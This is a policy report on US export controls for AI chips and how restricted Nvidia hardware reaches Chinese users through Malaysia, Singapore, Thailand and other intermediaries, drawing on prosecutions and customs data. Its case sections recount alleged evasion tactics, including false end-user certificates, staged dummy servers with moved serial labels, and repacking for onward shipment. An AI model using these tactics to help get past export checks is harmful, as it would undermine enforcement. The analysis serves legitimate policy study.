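# Intermediary Jurisdictions and the Leakage of AI Chips, Computing Power and Model Access

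## What the chip controls restrict and why third countries matter

The United States restricts who may obtain the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Companies train and run large AI models in data centres that hold thousands of these chips, most of which are designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, has required a licence to send such chips to China, and for most of that time its default has been to refuse. The requirement is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

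Restricted chips still reach China despite the controls, and Chinese companies also use chips that never enter the country. Much of this happens through an intermediary jurisdiction, meaning a country or territory that is neither the exporter's nor the restricted user's. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates come up most often. "Leakage" means restricted users obtaining what a control is meant to deny them, whether or not anyone broke a law. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company data to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach Chinese users. It blames gaps in coordination and enforcement between jurisdictions.

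### Why governments reach for computing power

A government that wants to limit or monitor AI development could target training data, algorithms, finished models or computing power. The first three are information, which is easy to copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the usual case for targeting computing power. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can decline to supply them. Computing operations can be counted, and the count is a rough proxy for what a model will be able to do. Very few firms can make advanced chips or the machines that print them, so rules aimed at a handful of companies reach most of the world's supply. Ansari thinks the opportunity to govern AI this way is shrinking.

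Regulators target computing power for different reasons. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations because it presumes that such models pose systemic risk. BIS has a military purpose. In its preamble, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance.

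Export controls on chips also rest on several assumptions, which Ansari lists: someone can check after the sale who is using a chip and for what, someone can detect chips diverted through a third country, and a restricted company can't get the same computing power from a cloud provider. The controls themselves don't ensure any of this. That matters a good deal for chips in Johor or Bangkok, but little for chips that stay in Texas, where US investigators can go and look.

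### How the rules measure a chip

BIS sets performance limits instead of listing products by name. The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. One such computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks consist very largely of this step. The 2 follows an industry habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication. Including it puts fast, coarse arithmetic and slower, finer arithmetic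 on one scale: a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and a chip that does 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800.

Nvidia's H100, the chip that most analysts use as a reference, does about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. The datasheet figure already contains the factor of 2, so

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

"Dense" means the chip processes every number in the table. Manufacturers often advertise a higher rate for sparse tables, where the chip can skip some numbers, but BIS counts the dense rate. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest.

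The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the same category if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This second test covers small chips that a buyer could gather in large numbers. A lighter category covers chips somewhat below these thresholds.

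Chips differ so much in computing power that a bare count can mislead, so analysts convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, bases the unit on dense 8-bit operations per second. In its table, 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, equal 126 H100e, or about 0.32 each. The same ratio gives the A100 a TPP of about 5,000, just over the control threshold. The table's figures for mixes of chips imply that the newer B200 is worth roughly 2.5 H100e.

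Converting chips to H100e requires choosing an arithmetic precision, and using 16-bit or 4-bit operations could change how many older chips equal a newer one. Counting operations also does not measure how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which BIS controls separately. The total in H100e also depends on the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI found that its estimate and two earlier ones were fairly close in number of chips but further apart in H100e, because each assumed different shares of old and new models.

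### How US law follows a chip abroad

The EAR continue to apply to US products after export, whereas most countries' export rules eventually stop applying. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover every item in the United States and every US-origin item "wherever located". They also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts, usually 25 per cent of the value, or 10 per cent for countries under the strictest embargoes.

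Suppose a company in Malaysia buys a server built in California. If it sells the server to another company in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer, meaning a handover within a single foreign country. If the second company then ships the server to Shenzhen, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. Either step can require a US licence, even though no American takes part. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* states that a US-origin item stays subject to the regulations however many times it changes hands.

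On its own this would leave a large gap, because factories in Taiwan make the chips that Nvidia designs, and a server assembled in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia may never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad comes under the EAR if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines, so one qualifying machine in a foreign chip factory can be enough.

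The advanced computing version of the rule applies when an item is of a listed kind, such as a chip over the TPP thresholds or a computer that contains one, and there is "knowledge" that it is going to a covered destination. In the text that applied in November 2024, the covered destinations were certain groups of countries, plus any company based in Macau, or in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR). By April 2026 the text covered any location worldwide. The Taiwanese-built server on its way to an ordinary Malaysian buyer is therefore now subject to the EAR from the start, whereas under the older wording it was not subject to them until somebody knew that it was going on to China.

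Whether a shipment subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the use. The rules for third countries have differed sharply from those for China. BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence for China, but until November 2026 it required no licence to send the same chip to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent. The main exception was the headquarters test, which is based on where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, regardless of where the chips will be located. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement from 17 November 2023 and confirms that BIS still enforces it. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary has therefore needed a licence where a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent has not, which gives the subsidiary a strong incentive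 to hide its Chinese ownership.

In October 2022 BIS first controlled advanced chips by their performance, targeting China. In October 2023 it simplified the thresholds, extended the licence requirement to more countries and added the headquarters test. In January 2025 BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set out a worldwide licensing system, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from the United States to China to case-by-case review, but kept the presumption of denial for chips that reach China through a third country. In November 2026 BIS extended the licence requirement to chips that serve Chinese customers remotely.

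US export law applies well beyond US borders, but investigators have less reach there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the US agencies' slogan, "the law follows the goods", and describes what that requires in practice. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but the Justice Department needs an indictment and usually an extradition to put one on trial. To trace a chip once a foreign company owns it, investigators need that company's records and perhaps access to its buildings, which may be impractical without a formal arrangement with the host government. An intermediary state breaks no US rule by declining to help, and investigators then cannot trace the chip past its border.

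### From Nvidia to the data centre

Nvidia's chips reach data centres by several paths. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy complete machines from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. In the longest path, the chips pass through a distributor and then a reseller before reaching the data centre's operator. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These distributors rarely sell to end customers and instead supply a great many resellers, which are mostly small and spread around the world.

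Each firm knows the firm it sells to. On the longest path, Nvidia sells to a server builder, the server builder sells to a distributor, and the distributor sells to a reseller. Only the reseller deals with the buyer who will operate the machine, so what Nvidia learns about that buyer depends on what the firms in between pass back.

Legal responsibility weakens at about the same point. Nvidia and the server builders are not accountable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. BIS has tried to strengthen this standard. Warning signs in a transaction, which it calls red flags, create a duty to ask questions, and a seller may not "self-blind" by avoiding information. But a normal-looking order from a reseller with a plausible customer raises no red flag. With any product sold through resellers, I think a careful seller has good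 reason to check its direct customer and much less reason to investigate that customer's customer.

Companies further down the supply chain also understand the rules less well. When BIS invited comments on the 2022 controls, one commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them, and that smaller firms would either break them unknowingly or refuse lawful business to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the thresholds. The complaint applies most to small resellers outside the United States at the far end of the chain, which have to work out a chip's classification and their customer's ultimate parent company.

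Even a perfect record of sales would not show who uses the chips after a data-centre operator buys them. The operator may be exactly who it claims to be, keep every chip at the declared address, and still rent the chips to companies the seller has never heard of. BIS's own records are little help because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, licence applications and export filings show what has been shipped over time but not what is in a building today.

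### Three kinds of leakage

Leakage may involve a chip, the use of a chip, or the use of a model that runs on chips. US law has treated these very differently.

**Diverted hardware.** Diversion means sending a controlled item to a user, place or use other than the one declared or authorised. It often involves transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate country on the way to their real destination. Transshipment is common in trade and legal when the paperwork is honest, but moving a restricted chip on to China without the required licence violates US law, regardless of who does it or where they are. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, which helps explain why sellers there advertise openly enough for journalists to find them. Most of what the public knows about diversion comes from press investigations and indictments. Indictments contain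 prosecutors' allegations, and courts have not yet ruled on most of them.

**Rented computing power.** A company in Shanghai can log in to chips in Malaysia over a network and train a model on them. This remote access involves no further shipment once the chips are in place. In April 2026 Epoch AI described it as generally permitted, subject to restrictions on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists. That held until the November 2026 rule. Remote access before the rule was mostly lawful, with some doubt because BIS used the rule to make claims about the legal status of past deployments. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls those claims contestable.

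**Model access.** A user can also send questions to a finished AI model through an app or a programming interface, without obtaining any hardware. The chips and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay in the provider's data centre. The AI Diffusion Rule created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but BIS announced within months that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed the weights category. Such a control would in any case apply only to copies of the model, which a customer who only asks it questions never receives. Which countries and customers may have an account therefore depends mostly on the AI companies' own terms of service. Someone who gets around those terms through a third country has usually broken a contract but may not have broken any export rule. A restricted company can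 still gain a lot this way, by using the model directly or by training its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

A restricted company can switch between these routes as prices and risks change, and a figure for one route is a poor guide to the others. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates, for example, cover chips and servers that physically entered China but not chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

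## How chips are diverted through resellers and shell companies

A diverted server usually changes hands several times between the factory and its user in China. A company with a plausible reason to own servers orders them, and someone assures the seller that the company will use them itself. The servers go to an intermediary jurisdiction, where workers may repack or relabel them before sending them on. A dealer in China then sells them to the final user. Investigators have worked out these routes from purchase orders, emails, customs entries and Chinese tenders.

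A few defendants have pleaded guilty. A guilty plea is stronger evidence than an indictment, but it covers only what that defendant admits. Researchers who use trade and procurement data can see only what someone reported, which may differ from what was shipped.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed charges against three men connected with the Californian server builder Super Micro. Wally Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Steven Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Willy Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The following account of prosecutors' allegations comes mainly from the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

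Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the court papers, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send the servers to China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

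Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro between 2024 and 2025. They allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and that "massive quantities" went there over the life of the scheme, but their announcement gives no total. News reports often conflate the two figures. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) described a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology, which a reader could easily take for the amount that reached China. Converting the $2.5 billion into H100e gives an answer about five times larger than converting the $510 million.

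As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's own compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped Company-1's executives control what auditors could access, and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases.

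The defendants also allegedly staged thousands of non-working dummy servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Super Micro's auditors visited one such warehouse in August 2025, and some of the same dummies were shown again in December for a US Commerce Department inspection. Before the December visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking the dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the dummies back into Super Micro boxes. An inspector who only counted boxes and read serial numbers could have missed the deception, but switching on a few machines chosen at random would have exposed it immediately.

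Sun pleaded guilty in a Manhattan federal court on 8 October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment contained only the first three. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive says that the three men deceived the company, and its independent directors have opened an investigation.

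### The buyer of record and the end-user statement

A diversion begins with a purchase order, and the seller can compare the size of the order with the age, business and staff of the company named on it. Some fronts would fail even a quick comparison. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes a Florida case in which prosecutors say two men set up a fake property company in Tampa to ship chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. A property company has no obvious use for AI chips. Prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s went to China this way between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s.

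The seller then asks the buyer to sign a statement of who will use the machines. A buyer can easily sign a false statement, so the seller learns more from anything that doesn't fit it. A case from March 2026 is unusually informative because the sellers' checks worked. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* accuses Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta of using the names of Thai companies to buy servers for China.

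In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company on behalf of a Thai buyer. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order. When the seller began to arrange a compliance review, English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the emails. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied in. In February, the designer of the chips tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not. The sale fell through. In April, English tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that sale also failed.

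The seller could see several warning signs without any investigative powers. A man in Atlanta was paying for a Thai company's servers, and the Thai company took no part in a discussion of its own order, although a businessman with a company in China did. The men's private messages, which investigators obtained later, are more explicit. In March 2024, Kelly drafted a pitch seeking firms to "act as a pass through partner for customers in China", and Zheng told him 28 minutes later to remove every mention of the country.

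The Daily Signal reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off federal law enforcement about the scheme. Super Micro's staff could evidently recognise a suspicious outsider, but in the larger case the alleged conspirators included a member of the company's board, who was much better placed than an outsider to overcome an objection.

The three men are accused of conspiracy, and when Gerut wrote in May 2026, prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges. Neither order was completed, so the $170 million should not be counted in any total of chips that reached China.

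Prosecutors in Singapore have built a case on the end-user statement alone. They charge it as fraud against the suppliers, so they do not have to prove a breach of American export law or show where the servers ended up. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) alleges that three officers of the Aperia Group, a set of three Singapore companies, lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by saying that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The three are the chief executive Alan Wei Zhaolun, the chief financial officer Jenny Lim and the head of sales Aaron Woon Guo Jie. Press reports value the servers in the case at about $390 million.

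A fourth man, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to others. He also allegedly presented himself as its employee, but the police say he controlled it. Claiming to lease servers is convenient for a reseller because a leasing firm has a reason to buy far more servers than it needs itself, and a seller can't easily tell a real leasing business from one that plans to resell. A company's name is also weak evidence of what it does. Luxuriate Your Life is an unusual name for a server company, but the name Aperia Cloud Services would give a seller little reason for suspicion.

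The police have also blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million (roughly US$43 million) and allege that about S$38 million of criminal proceeds went towards buying it. Wei faces 11 charges and denies them all in court, according to wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*. His companies also reject the accusations.

### Delivery and resale in the intermediate country

The seller has no direct knowledge of what happens to the servers after they reach the intermediate country. Records created there, including import declarations, warehouse leases and invoices between local firms, are held by companies and agencies that the seller may never deal with.

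The latest charges in the Singapore investigation concern this stage. On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, in connection with 917 servers. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that the two companies allegedly obtained the servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, an average of about 22 per transaction. Shi was Superphi's director and NJ Global's chief operating officer. He faces 41 counts, while NJ Global faces 35 and Superphi six. All three are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

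The police treat these purchases as money laundering. They allege that Aperia International obtained the servers by fraud, which made the servers the benefits of a crime, and that the buyers had reasonable grounds to believe this. The prosecution therefore depends on showing that Aperia committed fraud, and no court has yet ruled on that. The 917 servers came from the company at the centre of the $390 million case, so adding the two cases together would probably count the same servers twice.

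If the allegations are right, Aperia International was reselling servers while its officers were still telling suppliers that an Aperia company would use them. Under the EAR, such a sale is an in-country transfer, and the original supplier would not learn of it unless it asked to inspect the machines or required the buyer to report resales. A supplier that knew the servers were being resold to a company called NJ Global Financial might have asked questions.

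It is still unclear where these servers ended up. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that, according to preliminary investigations, Dell and Super Micro servers went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the final destination might be unknown (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). The published charges concern what the accused told suppliers and who bought the servers, and a conviction would not by itself establish that any chips reached China.

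Sales figures by country are a poor substitute for delivery records. According to AsiaOne, Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than one per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and that the rest of the revenue billed to businesses there involved no shipment into the country. Billing figures alone could therefore lead a researcher to greatly overstate how many chips pass through Singapore.

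Servers left in storage are a better clue to diversion. A data-centre operator earns money from a server only while it is running, and these machines lose value quickly as newer chips appear. An auditor should therefore worry about thousands of servers still boxed up in a rented warehouse months after delivery, as Company-1 is said to have displayed them, even if every serial number matches. An auditor should also worry if a customer can't show that it has enough space and electricity for the servers it has bought. Super Micro's compliance staff seem to have been checking for this, since the conspirators allegedly faked leases.

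### Repacking and the onward shipment

The shipment to China is the step that breaks US export law, and customs officers are best placed to see it. A local firm that imports servers and soon exports similar ones has probably not installed them. In earlier work with the New York Times, C4ADS found trade records for a Vietnamese company that appeared to do this, importing servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips and sending similar hardware on. Server builders ship in branded boxes with serial numbers on the outside, so plain packaging is another sign of diversion and gives customs officers good reason to open a box of expensive electronics.

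For its September 2026 report, C4ADS searched Southeast Asian trade data for restricted chips and identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million. An earlier investigation by All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that works from public records, found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, that went through Vietnam and Malaysia to two Chinese companies. In one example, it traced chips from a firm called Etron Vietnam to the similarly named Suzhou Etron Technologies in China. The two studies cover overlapping years and routes, so some shipments may appear in both.

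The 50 shipments C4ADS identified average $268,000 each, a little more than the average price of one server in the $170 million Thai order. Together they are worth less than three per cent of what prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of the Super Micro scheme. The total is probably this small because researchers can find a shipment only if somebody has described the restricted product in the records, and people who move servers into unmarked boxes are unlikely to write "H100" on the customs form. Trade data is therefore likely to turn up small or careless shippers and miss well-organised ones. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume".

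Logistics firms handle every consignment and can notice repacking that customs officers miss, but some of their staff may be involved in the diversion. In Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation centred on Texas, prosecutors accuse two men of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI firm. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that a Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had already pleaded guilty in that investigation to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips, so less got through than the $160 million figure suggests.

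### Resale in China

Selling these chips is legal inside China, so sellers there have less to hide, and public institutions publish what they buy. Using procurement contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, C4ADS identified at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 a chip. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), the chips came through companies without the usual credentials, under multimillion-dollar contracts that covered many products and vendors. A US regulator scanning the contract titles would therefore see a large order for laboratory equipment.

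Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, used more than 3,800 military and government procurement records to trace a network of 374 companies and institutions, including army units, defence universities, state-owned firms and shell companies. Many notices named Nvidia products, and the military published some of these notices on its own procurement sites. The records cover A100s and H100s but also A800s and H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and could lawfully sell there until BIS tightened its thresholds in October 2023. Later purchases of A800s and H800s may be resales of old stock, and a purchase notice doesn't prove that the chips were delivered.

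Neither study is meant to count all the chips that reach Chinese users. Private companies don't have to publish their purchases, and they presumably buy far more than 56 chips in half a year. But a tender names a supplier, so investigators can start there and work back towards the importer. Manufacturers can also trace diverted systems when users ask for support. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for such systems. If someone in China asks for help with a server that was sold to a firm in Singapore, the manufacturer can use the serial number to find the original sale.

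### What the known cases have in common

The Super Micro, Thai and Singapore cases all involve a buyer in Southeast Asia and an allegedly false account of who would use the servers. Middlemen between the seller and the real customer are also common. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds a similar pattern across five American prosecutions, with companies that looked legitimate, transit through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. Insiders may matter too, because a seller's checks on its customers do little good if its own staff help them pass. Besides the charges against Liaw and Chang, Taiwanese authorities have reportedly indicted Nvidia employees over exports of prohibited servers to China (Dent, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, 2026).

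These cases may not be typical of diversion as a whole. An anonymous tip started the Singapore investigation, and sellers' suspicions exposed the Thai orders. Cautious smugglers who deal in small lots and keep China out of their messages are less likely to appear in court records. American prosecutors also find it easier to charge people they can arrest. Liaw, Kelly, English and Hsu all lived in the United States. So did the owner of a Californian technology company whom federal agents arrested in autumn 2026 over more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. A scheme run entirely from Malaysia or Hong Kong might never produce an American defendant, so people in the United States are probably overrepresented in court records.

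Because investigations take years, the conduct in these cases dates mostly from 2023 to 2025, and smugglers may since have changed their routes or stopped shipping chips to China. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is more than twice the amount it could trace to indictments and press investigations, which gives some idea of how much the court cases may miss. The cases are also a poor guide to companies that import chips under their own names and keep them in their own data centres, as Megaspeed, the largest reported importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, says it does.

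## Data-centre operators as importers of record

Unlike a shell company, a cloud company can easily explain why it needs a thousand servers, because its ordinary business is to import chips in bulk and rent them out. It has buildings, electricity contracts and paying customers, and it appears openly on customs documents as the importer of record, the company legally responsible for bringing the goods in. A seller may therefore see none of the warning signs that stopped the Thai orders.

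An operator can therefore use imported chips in several ways. It may host them for customers in the region. It may rent them to a Chinese company, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. Or it may install some of them, show those to inspectors and send the rest to China. The paperwork looks the same in every case, and one company could do all three with different chips. Megaspeed of Singapore is the largest publicly known case. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating it, no charges against it are public, and it denies wrongdoing.

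### Founding and ownership

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company. In March 2023, five months after the first US chip controls, it took its present name and ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Thairath describes Huang Le Limited as a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, a businesswoman also known as Alice Huang. She was Megaspeed's managing director until November 2023. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports from company records that Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, became the sole owner that month.

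It is hard to tell who is behind Swiftdata. Its sole director, Tan Yong Pong (Reuters spells the name Peng), is also Megaspeed's sole director. When a Straits Times reporter visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, an interior design firm was using it. That is odd for a company that owns so much hardware, but it proves little, because many companies register at an address where they do no work.

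It is unclear from Megaspeed's accounts who paid for the chips. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports from the company's filings that its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. Yet financing brought in only $10 million in cash in 2023, and the company recorded less than $1 million of cash spent on investment in 2024, so shareholders' cash evidently did not buy billions of dollars' worth of servers.

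Customers' deposits may explain part of it. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes internal documents that Reuters reviewed. Two entries from March 2025 list Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, with refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both entries amended a deal to supply computing power until March 2028.

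Each deposit comes to about $3.45 million a unit. Megaspeed advertises Nvidia racks that hold 72 chips, and 72 of the newest chips it imported in 2025 would cost about $3.2 million at their customs value. If the units are racks, Alibaba's subsidiary deposited roughly the full price of hardware that Megaspeed would own. Under the headquarters test, Apex would have needed a licence to buy the chips itself because its parent is based in China, but Megaspeed could buy them and rent them to Apex without one, as long as its own ultimate parent was outside China.

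Megaspeed's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, are therefore important. C4ADS used corporate data to trace Megaspeed's ownership beyond its registered shareholder and described a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. But according to Crypto News Navigator, an Nvidia spokesperson said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and was wholly owned and operated outside China.

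### The gap in the chip count

Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Nvidia's count for US officials was 50,000 lower, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

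Accounts differ on what Nvidia was counting. Stanciuc describes a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, while Crypto News Navigator describes a gap between imports and the hardware in use. A sales count could be low because server builders had not told Nvidia about every sale, in which case the missing chips might be running where they should be. A shortfall would be more worrying if Nvidia's staff were counting machines in data centres, because they would have looked for the chips and not found them.

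Timing may explain some of the gap. Malaysian trade records show at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, arriving in November 2025. If Nvidia finished its count before then, those chips account for about a third of the difference. Customs data can also overstate a total. A batch that moves from Malaysia to Indonesia may appear in both countries' records, and when a form lists "servers", an analyst has to estimate how many chips each one holds.

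Nvidia says the missing chips were in storage. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. New data centres often open late, so an operator may well have chips before it has anywhere to install them. But at the average import value of about $34,000 a chip, 50,000 chips cost roughly $1.7 billion, and no operator would want to leave that much hardware unused for long.

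The explanations that would imply wrongdoing are that Megaspeed or someone else sent the chips to China, sold them in Southeast Asia to a buyer who needed a licence, or installed them at an undisclosed site. Tom's Hardware, citing the New York Times, reports that US officials alleged Megaspeed had redirected systems to sites in Malaysia and Indonesia run by its subsidiary Speedmatrix, which could have given Chinese users remote access to the chips or served as a staging post for reexport. A missing chip is equally consistent with remote access and with diversion through reexport.

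Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. They may know the customer by a subsidiary's name, or Nvidia may have made a mistake. Either way, some of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia counted may need checking again. The other 50,000 have not yet been publicly accounted for, but no public evidence places any of them in China, so it would be wrong to add them to a total for smuggling.

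### What the dollar figures count

Published values for Megaspeed's hardware range from $2 billion to $13.3 billion, mostly because they count different things. Tom's Hardware gives the lowest figure, up to $2 billion, which covers only chips such as the H100 and H800 that Megaspeed obtained through Aivres Systems, a US subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. That figure also predates much of what is now known.

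The $4.6 billion figure is the customs value of the 136,000 chips. C4ADS gives the same total for 2022 to 2025. Thairath's count starts in 2023, but Megaspeed was hardly in business before 2024, so the extra year can't matter much. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives a range of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion. These are the best figures for what physically arrived, but they are a minimum because they come from two countries' records and Megaspeed also has a subsidiary in Thailand.

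The $13.3 billion figure comes from documents Reuters reviewed, which cover 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The approvals include equipment orders, customers' deposits, data-centre agreements, loans and amendments to earlier deals, so the same rack could appear once when Megaspeed ordered it and again when Apex paid a deposit on it. Reuters could not establish which deals went through or whether any needed export licences were obtained, and it found no evidence in the documents that hardware had reached China.

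One of the agreements is for computing capacity rather than hardware. It added 44,820 petaflops for $1.1 billion (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 22,600 H100s if the contract counts dense 8-bit operations, or about twice as many if it counts 16-bit ones. Adding the contract's price to the cost of the chips that supply the capacity would count the same computing power twice.

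### Nvidia as supplier and inspector

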